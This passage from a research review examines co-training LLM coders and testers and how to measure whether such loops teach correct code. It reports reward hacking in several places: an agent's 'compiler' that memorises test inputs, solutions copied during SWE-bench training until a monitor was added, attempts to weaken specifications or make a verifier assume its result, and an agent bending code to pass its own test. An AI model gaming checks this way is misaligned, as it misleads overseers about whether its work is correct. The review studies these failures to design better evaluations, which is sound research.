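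- **The most revealing inputs are also the hardest to answer.** *CoSPlay* notes that inputs aimed at likely failures have outputs that are harder to predict, so its vote can discard some of the most useful tests.

Models often get a test's expected output wrong, even on simple tasks. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found 151 errors in tests that three AI tools wrote for HumanEval's short problems, and wrong expected outputs were the most common kind.

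For small models, writing a correct test for a competition problem may be no easier than writing a correct program. CURE's 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct tests more often than correct programs only after training. That training relied on trusted tests, and the model may have learned to choose easier inputs instead of working out the outputs for difficult ones.

Larger models are better at both writing code and testing it. Ficek and colleagues found that models which solved more problems generally wrote more useful tests, so a model that is weak at coding is likely to write weak tests too. On problems based on HumanEval, ten tests by Llama 3.1 8B ranked the best of five solutions first 55.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 88.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

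When DeepSeek-R1 wrote 25 tests instead of 10, its success rate rose from 83.8% to 91.6% on the HumanEval-based problems, but only from 77.5% to 80.3% on those based on MBPP. The smaller gain on the MBPP problems could come from the model repeatedly misreading the same descriptions, or from its tests repeatedly missing the same edge cases.

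## Does a separate tester solve the problem?

A tester with its own weights can be trained without changing the coder, but published experiments give little sign that separate weights alone make the coder much better. Code-A1 and UTRL, the two main systems that train a coder and a tester against each other, use a reference solution to check which tests are valid, and this check seems to matter more than the separate weights.

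### Opposed rewards and a store of past failures

Code-A1 starts with two copies of one Qwen2.5-Coder model, a coder and a tester. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the tester on example tests so that it learns the assertion format, then train both copies with GRPO. The coder writes eight programs for each question. For each program, the tester reads the question's description and the program, then writes eight suites of five tests, for a total of 320 tests per question.

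Code-A1 then runs the reference solution on every test input. It drops a test if the input makes the solution crash or if the test repeats another in the suite. If only the expected output is wrong, Code-A1 corrects it, and the tester loses some reward. For example, Code-A1 turns t3 into t2.

The coder's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the tester's reward rises as that share falls. Code-A1 also keeps a store of tests that earlier programs failed, which Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. Each stored test has a counter that rises when a program fails the test and falls when a program passes it. Code-A1 removes the test when its counter reaches zero. If a question has stored tests, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored and new tests.

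Suppose the store holds t2 and the tester writes only t1. Programs A and B both pass t1, but only A passes t2, so A earns 1 and B earns 0.5. Without the store, both would earn 1 and the coder would learn nothing from the comparison.

The store is also meant to push the tester toward harder tests. The tester's reward is

α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Without stored tests, difficulty is 1 minus the program's pass rate on the new tests. With them, it is

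(pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1) / 2

However, GRPO compares the eight suites written for one program, and that program's pass rate on the stored tests is the same for all eight, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The store therefore affects the tester mainly by halving the weight of difficulty relative to validity. This fits the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing the store lowered the coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.78%, but barely changed the tester's combined score for validity and mutation (7.14% to 6.99%).

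The main runs use α = 0.5. Rewarding validity alone (α = 1) or difficulty alone (α = 0) made both the coder and the tester worse. The correction step helps explain the failure at α = 0. If the reference solution supplies the right output, a wrong answer doesn't lower the tester's reward, so the reward doesn't train the tester to predict what a program should return.

In one case, the coder had to write a program that finds all the distinct triples in a list that add up to a target. Its program could list the same triple twice, but it passed the dataset's tests and the untrained tester's tests. After training, the tester exposed the bug by writing lists with many repeated values, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

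### How much of the gain comes from the split?

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two other ways of training the coder. One used the tests that come with the dataset. The other used a single model that wrote both programs and black-box tests. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench:

| Training | 1.5B parameters (%) | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
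| Tests from the dataset | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model, black-box tests | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Most of the improvement occurs with all three methods. From the smallest model size to the largest, Code-A1's average score is 1.07, 1.48 and 0.33 points higher than the single model's, and 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points higher than with training on the dataset's tests. Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs. In the CoVer experiments, a second run of the same method moved the average by 0.35 to 0.6 points, so the lead at 7 billion parameters could easily be chance. At 1.5 billion, about two thirds of the lead over the single model comes from HumanEval+, where the difference is three or four of 164 problems. Still, Code-A1 beats the single model in eight of the nine comparisons by size and benchmark.

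The single model probably had the reference solutions too. Wang and colleagues do not state this, but they say its later steps follow the Code-A1 design, and their settings use the same reward program and α for both methods. If so, the near-tie does not show that a model can safely train on its own unchecked tests. A reference solution for each of 9,688 questions is a far stronger check than ZeroCoder's 10 labelled tasks.

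Several variants of the 1.5-billion-parameter run help explain where Code-A1's small lead comes from:

| How the coder's tests are made | Average code score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 |
| Trained Code-A1 tester, suites fixed before training | 56.75 |
| Code-A1, tester writes inputs only | 56.59 |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.23 |
| One model, black-box tests | 55.88 |
| Untrained tester, suites fixed before training | 55.40 |
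| Code-A1, tester cannot see the program | 55.00 |

A separate tester with its own weights did slightly worse than the single model when it couldn't see the program. This may be because the single model ran all eight programs on the same test suites, while Code-A1 writes different suites for each program. If the tester can't see the program, those differences are random and make the programs harder to compare fairly.

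Letting the separate tester see the program added 1.95 points. The experiment didn't test one model doing both jobs while also seeing its own programs, so it can't show whether the split was necessary.

The coder scored 56.75% when trained with fixed suites from the trained tester, only 0.20 points less than when both models were trained together. Most of the benefit therefore came from better tests, with little sign that the tests had to change as the coder improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that these suites can replace human annotation. But the tests that the suites replaced came from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so the experiment probably compares two sets of model-written tests.

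The two approaches also produced testers of similar quality. At 7 billion parameters, 37.2% of the Code-A1 tester's tests were correct, compared with 35.1% of the single model's. But the single model had the higher mutation score, 55.6% compared with 53.1%. The same pattern holds at the two smaller sizes. If seeing the program had taught the Code-A1 tester to find subtler bugs, its mutation score should have been higher than the single model's.

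Wang and colleagues also compare Code-A1 with CURE. Their 7-billion-parameter model scores 70.72%, while CURE's 14-billion-parameter model scores 68.05%. They acknowledge that the starting models differ. Qwen2.5-Coder, the model behind Code-A1, already scored 68.35% before Code-A1's training, so this comparison gives no evidence that separate weights help.

### What the reference solution contributes

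When the Code-A1 tester wrote only inputs during training, its job was to find useful ones, and the reference solution supplied the answers. The share of its complete tests that were correct fell from 16.3% before training to 11.2% afterwards, but the coder still reached 56.59%.

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) uses a reference solution in a similar way. Its system, UTRL, trains two copies of Qwen3-4B in turn, one as the coder and one as the tester. The tester sees only the task description and writes 12 tests, and UTRL drops every test that the reference solution fails. This keeps t3 out of the coder's training, but it also discards the input [5,5,3], which Code-A1 would have kept with a corrected output.

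UTRL's reward applies to the whole suite:

0.85 × share of programs caught + 0.15 × validity

A test suite catches a program if the program fails at least one valid test. In an example with programs A, B and C and tests t1 to t4, UTRL drops t3 as invalid. The other three tests catch B and C, or 2/3 of the programs. No valid test can catch A. The validity score is the number of valid tests divided by 12, or by the total number of tests if the tester writes more than 12, so it is 3/12 here. Combining the two scores gives a full reward of 0.60.

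The minimum of 12 prevents the tester from earning the full validity reward with one easy test. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the tester wrote very few tests, all trivial. When they removed the validity reward, more than half of the tests were invalid. With the full formula, the share was below 35%, still enough to mislead a coder if no reference solution filters the suite. The formula doesn't penalize repeats, so 12 copies of t2 would earn the maximum on this task, although the prompt calls for different tests.

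Training on tests written under UTRL raised the coder's accuracy on 945 competition problems from about 7% to 15.3%. Lee and colleagues reached 15.9% when they trained the same model on the dataset's trusted tests. The gap was larger in the share of trusted tests passed, which was 39.1% with UTRL's tests and 42.3% with the trusted ones. UTRL's tests can therefore nearly replace a trusted suite for training, provided that every task has a correct program.

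The two models had little time to adapt to each other. Lee and colleagues trained the tester for 50 steps, the coder for 370 and the tester for another 100. After the coder's training, the share of programs the tester caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%, then rose to 44.7% as the tester trained again. They conclude that the improved coder made the tester's task harder. But the share also falls because a better coder writes more correct programs.

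Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same starting model and the same 4,500 training tasks. They used each tester's suites to choose among 32 solutions by Qwen3-14B. The solutions chosen with UTRL's suites were correct on 15.9% of tasks, compared with 12.7% for CURE's suites and 24.4% for the trusted tests. UTRL had separate weights, but it also had reference solutions and a reward for whole suites, whereas CURE rewards each test separately. Any of these differences could explain UTRL's lead over CURE, and they did not train a version of UTRL with shared weights.

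### A tester with no coder to train

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a tester with 0.6 billion parameters and left the coder unchanged. During training, the tester sees a task and a program assumed to be correct, then writes a test suite. It loses reward if the suite crashes or the program fails it. If the program passes, the reward grows with branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the suite runs. The reward rises steeply near full coverage to encourage the tester to reach rare branches, and is higher for more complex programs.

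CVeDRL's trained tester helps choose among finished programs. A randomly chosen GPT-4o-mini solution was correct on 71.3% of MBPP+ tasks. Choosing with the trained tester's test suites raised this to 76.9%, compared with 73.7% for the untrained tester and 75.2% for CodeRM, a tester with 8 billion parameters. The trained tester needed only about ten tests to reach its best performance.

A coder cannot collude with this tester, but the tester's reward still encourages it to copy a program's output into the test as the expected result. This is safe in training because the researchers assume that every training program is correct. It becomes harmful when the tester helps choose among candidate programs that may be wrong.

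Branch coverage does little to prevent this. Program A has no branches to miss, so t1 and t2 earn the same reward, and there is no wrong program to show that t2 is more useful. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CVeDRL has difficulty distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, and suggest adding mutated code. Whether or not a tester shares weights with a coder, its training needs to include wrong programs for its reward to favour tests that catch them.

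### Can the two jobs interfere?

Separate weights might also help because training a model for one job can make it worse at another. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) studied this in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* by training a 3-billion-parameter coding model to write programs, repair failed ones using error messages, and choose the better of two programs. This was not a unified loop, because the model did not write tests and all its execution rewards came from MBPP's own tests.

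They trained only an adapter, a set of added weights about 1% the size of the model. One version used ordinary GRPO on 311 problems. The other also trained the same adapter on the repair and comparison tasks. Over six rounds of combined training, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. The final model solved 77.4% of the problems in HumanEval, which they never used for training, down from 79.6% before training.

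After five rounds, ordinary GRPO still scored 79.6% on HumanEval, while the combined version scored 77.1%. The combined version's output probabilities had also moved about 34 times as far from the original model's. The average length of its training answers had fallen from 185 tokens in the first round to 95. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the very short answers in the comparison task changed how the model usually wrote code.

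The evidence is thin because each version was trained once, and the gap on HumanEval after five rounds is about four problems. The combined version also received more updates, so extra training alone might explain some of the change. Even the repair training did not clearly help, since the model fixed 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 after.

Batjargal and Tomuro recommend a separate adapter for each job but did not test this. Writing tests may also interfere less than the tasks in their study, because a test is code and requires the model to work out what a program should return. In CoVer, training the coder and tester with shared weights improved the coder more than training the coder alone.

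### Separate weights, same misreading

Giving the coder and the tester separate weights removes the incentive to collude, as does giving each role separate credit, but neither change corrects a misreading that was present before training. Code-A1 and UTRL each start with two copies of the same model, so both copies may share a misreading, with the coder writing B and the tester writing t3.

Giving the tester and coder opposed rewards can make this worse if there is no reference solution. Suppose the tester earns reward whenever a program fails. Writing t3 then earns it full reward against program A, which is correct, and nothing against program B. The coder therefore earns more by writing B than by writing A. Code-A1 and UTRL prevent this by using a reference solution.

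Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solution in future versions of Code-A1. But if most of the coder's programs are copies of B, they will agree on 5 as the output for [5,5,3], and the correction step will turn t2 into t3. Starting the tester from a different model family would probably reduce shared errors without removing them, but neither Code-A1 nor UTRL tried this.

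### A check the model cannot rewrite

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets a specification, a precise logical statement of what the code must do. Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every allowed input. For the running task, a specification could require that:

- the list x contains at least two different values
- the result r occurs in x
- some element m of x is larger than r
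- every element of x is either at most r or equal to m

The first line excludes [5,5], so nobody has to decide what the program should return for it. Program B breaks the third line on [5,5,3] because it returns 5, and no element is larger than 5. The verifier therefore cannot prove that B meets the specification, even if nobody thinks to test that input.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that measured the effect of adding tests, trained models with this kind of check in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Their models write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, or in Python, which a verifier called Nagini checks. The specification is fixed, and the model writes the program and the annotations that help the verifier complete the proof. It can revise both for up to 20 turns.

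The verifier lists the conditions it couldn't prove, and Ma and colleagues use this list to calculate the weighted share that were proved, from 0 to 1. This gives a training signal even when every attempt fails. They fix the full set of conditions before the model starts, so it can't raise the share by adding easy ones. A complete proof adds 2 to the score.

The model could still cheat by changing the specification or by making the verifier assume what it should prove. A separate audit checks for both. According to the paper's ranking, an attempt that changes the specification scores between −1 and 0, below any honest attempt, and one that makes the verifier assume the result scores −2 or less. The formula as printed doesn't quite match this ranking, because it withholds the bonus of 2 only when the proof check fails. Unless "verified" also requires an unchanged specification, an attempt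 that weakens the specification could score between 1 and 2.

For a model with 35 billion parameters, training raised the share of Dafny problems with a complete proof from 66.1% to 93.5%. The same training with an all-or-nothing reward raised it to 71.0%. Smaller models gained less, with the 14-billion-parameter model improving from 41.8% to 50.0%, so the largest model's results may not carry over to the sizes used in most unified loops.

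Ma and colleagues also added a separate model trained only to write proof annotations. They froze its weights, let it rewrite the annotations in each submission, and kept the better result. Without this second model, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% on the Dafny problems. The second model could safely help because the verifier checked its work as strictly as the first model's.

The weak point is now the specification. Suppose someone misreads "distinct" and specifies the second item from the end of the sorted list. The verifier would accept B and reject A, and both results would be correct for that specification. A specification can also be too weak. If the example lacked its last line, a program that returns the smallest value would satisfy it.

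Real software makes this harder. The median specification in the Dafny benchmark is 16 lines long, compared with 117 in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on issues from public Python projects. In one SWE-Proof experiment, the model had to verify a Python program that captured the required behaviour and also write a patch for the real codebase. At best, the model verified 88.1% of the programs, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the projects' hidden tests.

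That gap could have causes other than errors in the specifications, because the verifier never checked the patch. A model could prove the small program correct and then make a mistake in the codebase, and the hidden tests may also have faults. Still, a correct proof did not guarantee a working fix. Ma and colleagues also note that researchers who let models write specifications have found weakened ones. A loop in which the model wrote the specification would again let it choose the standard for its own work.

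### Why a fixed check may stop being enough

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argue that every automatic check only approximates what people want, and that training makes this more serious because the model can learn to exploit the difference. They judge a check by whether it is practical to run in large-scale training, whether it reflects what people want, and whether it holds up as the model improves. They consider unit tests practical to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but say they cover only a small part of what people want. They conclude that developers must keep improving the check along with the model.

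Their software repair experiments give some support for this. During training, their model's attempts succeeded 72.3% of the time when it retrieved existing solution material, compared with 60.0% overall, so reinforcement learning would make this shortcut more common. A separate tester might not help, because the problem is how the model obtained the fix, and a copied fix can be correct.

The Qwen Team therefore added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that watches the model as it works. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results show that repairing particular weaknesses can bring large gains, but they do not prove the stronger claim that every fixed check will eventually fail.

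The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The theorem matters less for the kind of verifier Ma and colleagues use, which does not have to decide every case because it can reject a correct program when the model has not supplied enough of a proof. It is still difficult to state what people want the program to do.

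Code-A1 and UTRL improve part of the check during training, because their testers learn to choose more revealing inputs. The reference solutions stay the same, so if one is based on a misreading of the task, a better tester will find more inputs on which correct programs lose reward.

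## How can one tell whether the loop teaches correct code?

The average reward rises during training if the coder writes more correct programs, but it also rises if the tests become easier to pass. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and use a simple model that shows why the reward can't separate the two causes. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, ρ⁺ the probability that a wrong program earns the reward, and ρ⁻ the probability that a correct program misses it. The average reward is then

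ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

Suppose 40% of the programs are correct, wrong programs earn the reward 20% of the time, and correct ones miss it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.48. It rises to 0.60 if the share of correct programs grows to 57%, but also if the coder doesn't improve and wrong programs start to earn the reward 40% of the time.

In ZeroCoder, the coder's average reward is the share of solutions that the selector picks. With MaxPass, this average reaches 1 whenever all eight solutions pass the same number of tests, whether they are all copies of program A or all copies of program B.

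The factor in brackets, which Gupta and Joshi call J, also shows how much the coder can learn. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between the rewards of correct and wrong programs matters. On average, that difference is J. In the example, J stays at 0.7 if the coder improves but falls to 0.5 if the tests weaken. To measure J, one also runs the same programs on trusted tests and counts how often the two verdicts differ in each direction.

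Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped unit-test rewards at random. They measured the quality of the rewards by J, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. The model's final score was 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones. The model learned nothing at J = 0 and collapsed below it. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more damage than random ones. In an arithmetic experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A misreading shared by the coder and tester is closer to this kind of error, because the coder can earn the reward by repeating it.

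### What each failure looks like

Several measurements together can distinguish cases that the reward alone cannot. The table lists the patterns to expect when researchers run programs on hidden, trusted tests and check self-written tests against a reference solution. The mutation score here counts only valid tests.

| What happens in training | Reward | Accuracy on hidden tests | Share of valid tests | Mutation score |
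| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coder improves | up | up | steady | steady |
| Both roles improve | up or down | up | up | up |
| Tests become trivial | up | flat | up | down |
| Tests become wrong at random | down | flat or down | down | down |
| A shared misreading spreads | up | down | down | down |
| Programs bypass the test harness | up | flat or down | steady | steady |
| Only the answer format improves | up | up | steady | steady |

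The reward can fall when training is going well, because better tests catch more bugs. It can also rise while the model gets worse, as in Batjargal and Tomuro's adapter experiment, where the pass rate on training problems rose and the HumanEval score fell. No measurement in the table distinguishes better programs from better formatting, which requires a separate check.

### Five measures and what they miss

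One-shot accuracy is the basic measure of the coder:

one-shot accuracy = tasks solved by a single program / all tasks

One can test the model on tasks that were not used in training and count a task as solved if the model's program passes every trusted test. This measure misses any error that the trusted tests don't trigger. If no trusted test has an input where the maximum appears more than once, programs A and B score the same, and a loop that teaches the model to write B looks harmless. Public test suites also reject some correct programs.

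Test accuracy measures validity:

test accuracy = self-written tests that the reference solution passes / all self-written tests

The trivial test t4 gets the maximum score. The result also depends on the reference solution. LiveCodeBench doesn't supply one, so Fan and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem from a much larger Qwen model and kept one that passed all the official tests. This gave them reference solutions for 323 problems. If the official tests miss a mistake, the reference solution may share it with the smaller Qwen models whose tests it is used to check.

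The mutation score measures how well the tests catch faults in altered copies of the reference solution:

mutation score = test-and-copy pairs in which the copy fails / all such pairs

This version averages over single tests, so it doesn't show whether tests repeat each other. Two tests that each reject a different half of the copies score 50%, and so do two identical tests that reject the same half. Counting the copies that at least one valid test rejects would give the first pair 100% and the second 50%. Some copies also behave exactly like the original, so no valid test can reject them. The small edits that produce the copies also often look nothing like the mistakes a model makes.

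Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks for which the solution that passes the most self-written tests is correct. It mixes the skill of the coder with that of the tester. In the Code-A1 experiments, Wang and colleagues measured it with 16 solutions and the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Coder | Tester | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| untrained | none, one-shot | 60.84 |
| untrained | untrained | 65.13 |
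| untrained | trained | 65.82 |
| trained | none, one-shot | 66.15 |
| trained | untrained | 67.45 |
| trained | trained | 67.81 |

Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.13% to 67.81%, but the gain from choosing among solutions fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. With the trained coder, the trained tester added only 0.36 points over the untrained one, and on HumanEval+ the gain there was one problem out of 164. If a paper reported only best-of-16 accuracy, readers could credit the tester with the coder's progress. The share of tasks with at least one correct sample is also useful, because it limits how often a tester can choose a correct program.

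Selection noise applies to loops with a selector:

selection noise = selected solutions that fail the trusted tests / all selected solutions

Noise, the share of selected samples that are wrong, should be reported next to the share of all samples that are wrong. A noise of 50% is good if 80% of all samples are wrong, but worse than picking at random if only 30% are. Noise can also fall just because the coder improved. Selectors can drift during training, so one measurement at the start is not enough. Noise also doesn't account for correct solutions that the selector leaves out.

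GRPO uses the score of every program in a group, so a good check must rank the whole group properly, not only pick the best program. Ficek and colleagues found that, on their HumanEval-based problems, ten tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ranked the best program first 79.1% of the time and the worst program last 80.7% of the time. AceCodeRM-32B, a model that scores programs without running them, did so 77.4% and 53.5% of the time. The two methods look almost equally good for choosing one answer, but they would give a code model quite different feedback in training.

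### Why validity and mutation score belong together

Fan and colleagues report both measures for LiveCodeBench, and either one alone would be misleading. The last column below divides the mutation score by the share of valid tests, which gives the average score of a valid test, assuming invalid tests score zero.

| Tester | Valid tests (%) | Mutation score (%) | Score per valid test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
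| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 99.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 84.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Same 7B model, trained with MaxPass | 74.1 | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| Same, with CodeT | 91.3 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Same, with B4, b = 10,000 | 75.2 | 20.1 | 26.7 |
| Same, with B4, b = 100,000 | 68.4 | 20.1 | 29.4 |

The untrained Qwen3-4B has the highest test validity in the table, but its tests reject fewer than one in ten faulty copies. More of these copies can be caught, since the trained 7-billion-parameter model rejected about twice as many of them. Either very easy inputs or assertions that barely use the function would explain the low rejection rate, and someone would have to read the tests to find out which it was.

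For the 7-billion-parameter model, training at least doubled the score per valid test with every selector, even where the share of valid tests fell. This measure assumes that invalid tests add nothing to the score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's low mutation score already suggested this, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model's figures are consistent with it. With B4 at b = 100,000, 31.6% of the tests were invalid. If the score counted mutated copies that fail invalid tests, those tests alone would put it near 30%, but the reported score is 20.1%. The same reasoning applies to MaxPass and the other B4 setting, so the rise probably reflects better tests.

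The fall in validity was also limited to LiveCodeBench. On MBPP, validity rose slightly with all four selectors, from 69.1% to between 69.6% and 72.5%, while the mutation score rose from 14.6% to about 36%.

Averaging validity and mutation score can reward tests that check nothing. Fan and colleagues average the two into one test score, so a tester that wrote only `assert True` would score 50%, from a validity of 100% and a mutation score of 0%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% before training and 50.9% afterwards, so by this measure its trained tester is barely better than one that checks nothing. Wang and colleagues multiply the two numbers instead, which gives `assert True` a score of 0. If the mutation score already leaves out invalid tests, it gives 0 to both trivial and nonsense tests by itself, and multiplying by validity counts validity twice.

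### Benchmarks of test writing

The same untrained model can score very differently on different benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a validity of 84.4% and a mutation score of 6.2% in the ZeroCoder paper, but a validity of 28.7% and a mutation score of 51.3% in the Code-A1 paper. Part of the difference comes from the tasks and part from the scoring. The mutation score in Code-A1 rises from 30.4% with one test to 51.3% with five, so Code-A1 appears to score the tests as a suite rather than one at a time.

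The Code-A1 figures come from a tenth of UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark built from 3,909 Python functions. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, 2025) introduced it to try to avoid two problems with earlier benchmarks: their functions were simple, and models may have seen them in training. On average, across the models Huang evaluated, 41.32% of tests were correct, and the mutation score was 40.21%. The tests ran an average of 45.10% of the statements and 30.22% of the branches.

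Huang found a strong correlation between how well models write tests and how well they write code, but a good score on a test-writing benchmark doesn't guarantee good code, so the coder has to be measured separately. When Wang and colleagues ran CURE's 4-billion-parameter model on their part of the benchmark, the product of its validity and mutation score was 21.3%, higher than the 19.7% of Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter tester. But its average code score was 58.3%, compared with 70.7% for Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter coder.

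TestCase-Eval replaces mechanical copies with mistakes that people made. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 human solutions, and evaluated 19 models. One task measures how many kinds of faults a model's test set covers. In the second, the model gets one wrong program and has to find an input that exposes it. The second task is a good measure of choosing inputs, but it doesn't test whether the model can give the right output. A model could pick [5,5,3] to expose program B and still wrongly give 5 as the expected output.

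### Comparing visible tests with hidden ones

If a program passes the tests that its author could see and fails equivalent hidden ones, the visible result overstated its quality. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turned this into a measurement for coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise code over many steps:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

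With t1 visible and t2 hidden, program A has a gap of 0 and program B has a gap of 1.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a hidden test uses both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both suites.

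Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points for Anthropic's Claude Code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. Giving agents more steps did not reliably shrink the gap.

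Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but a model can also produce a gap because it lacks ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they could build each feature but not make the features work together. The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate quality, but a person has to read the code to learn why they do.

The same subtraction can mislead in a unified loop, because self-written tests may also reject correct programs. Suppose 40% of programs are correct, 20% of wrong programs pass, and 30% of correct programs fail. The average reward is then 0.40, equal to the share of correct programs, so the gap is 0 even though the tests give the wrong result for 24% of all programs. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of error separately.

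Frontier models also rely too much on their own tests. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine of them long sequences of programming requests and checked each step with mostly hidden tests. When an agent reported a step as complete and named no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Qwen 3.8 Max once put the arguments of an email command in the wrong order, contrary to the standard in its workspace, to satisfy a test it had written. In successful runs of the same steps, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original software. These agents were not being trained, but a loop that rewarded passing such tests would reinforce the same mistake.

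### Gains that do not come from the reward

Even a real gain on hidden tests may have little to do with the self-written tests. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that were random, based only on formatting, or deliberately wrong. The models still improved substantially on standard mathematics benchmarks.

Later papers give different explanations, which may all be partly right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the training makes the model retrieve answers it memorised earlier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt wording, so a low starting score may be partly due to an unsuitable prompt. It also argues that random rewards, combined with a cap on each update, mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

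*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect depends on both the starting model and the prompt. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when they trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens for OLMo-2, an open model from outside the Qwen family. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

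Those experiments used mathematics, and the closest evidence on code is the reward-flipping experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. The model learned nothing at J = 0, which is the value for a coin-flip reward. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results in mathematics varied so much between models that one experiment can't show whether the same is true of the Qwen models in CURE, ZeroCoder and Code-A1.

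ZeroCoder's own results are a reason for caution. On Codeforces, Qwen3-4B solved 8.3% of problems before training and 12.3% to 14.7% after training as both coder and tester. Training only the coder, on tests the model wrote along the way, also raised the score to 12.3%, so at least 4 points of the gain didn't require training the tester. The model may have learned something from the untrained tester's tests, or just become better at reading input and printing output in the required form. But coder-only training didn't improve the average over all benchmarks, so practice with the format can't explain the whole result.

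Researchers can check for formatting gains by counting how many programs run at all. Suppose that before training, 60 of 100 programs run and 30 are correct, and that after training, 80 run and 40 are correct. Accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, but the share of running programs that are correct is still half.

Contamination, where benchmark problems appear in a model's earlier training data, makes a starting score hard to interpret. It affects scores both before and after the loop, so it doesn't automatically create a gain. But if the loop makes the model more likely to recall a stored solution, the resulting gain can look like better programming. Fan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to February 2025 to reduce this risk. Qwen3 came out later in 2025, so its training data could still include some of them.

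Small benchmarks add uncertainty. Suppose that on a benchmark of 300 problems, a trained model solves 25 that the original missed and misses 10 that the original solved. The gain is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. This standard error reflects only the choice of problems. Measuring how much the model might vary between training runs requires repeating the training.

### Which controls did the main papers run?

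Fan and colleagues (ZeroCoder) and Wang and colleagues (Code-A1) each compared their full method with training on supplied tests and with training on tests written by an untrained tester. Neither group ran a random-reward version or reported repeated training runs.

Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem for the coder's main results, which makes the evaluation steadier but does not measure differences between training runs. Like Wang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues trained only Qwen models, although they describe their three models as coming from different families. Shao and colleagues found the effect of random rewards in Qwen models.

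The CURE experiments include a coder-only version but also used only Qwen models. Other papers include some of the missing controls. Sol-Ver and CoVer report results for a Llama model, and CoVer and ERPO report repeated training runs.

### A minimal protocol

A convincing experiment would need at least these five parts:

1. A hidden suite of trusted tests that never affects training or the choice of checkpoint. It should cover the training tasks, to show how often the self-written tests are wrong, and also new tasks, to measure the coder. It needs inputs on which plausible readings of the description differ, such as [5,5,3]. Zeng and colleagues changed values in public tests so that memorised outputs would fail, and the same method works here.
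2. A version with a fixed tester. A frozen copy of the starting model writes the tests, while the selector, the tasks and the number of updates stay the same. The ZeroCoder experiments had no such version.
3. A version with random rewards. A weighted coin replaces the selector and picks solutions equally often, and the tester's rewards are random too. This is cheap, because no program has to run. At the speed that Fan and colleagues report, a full run of 150 steps would take about 24 hours on their four GPUs, and a coin-flip run about 3.5.
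4. A second model family, with every version repeated in it. Another size of Qwen model doesn't count.
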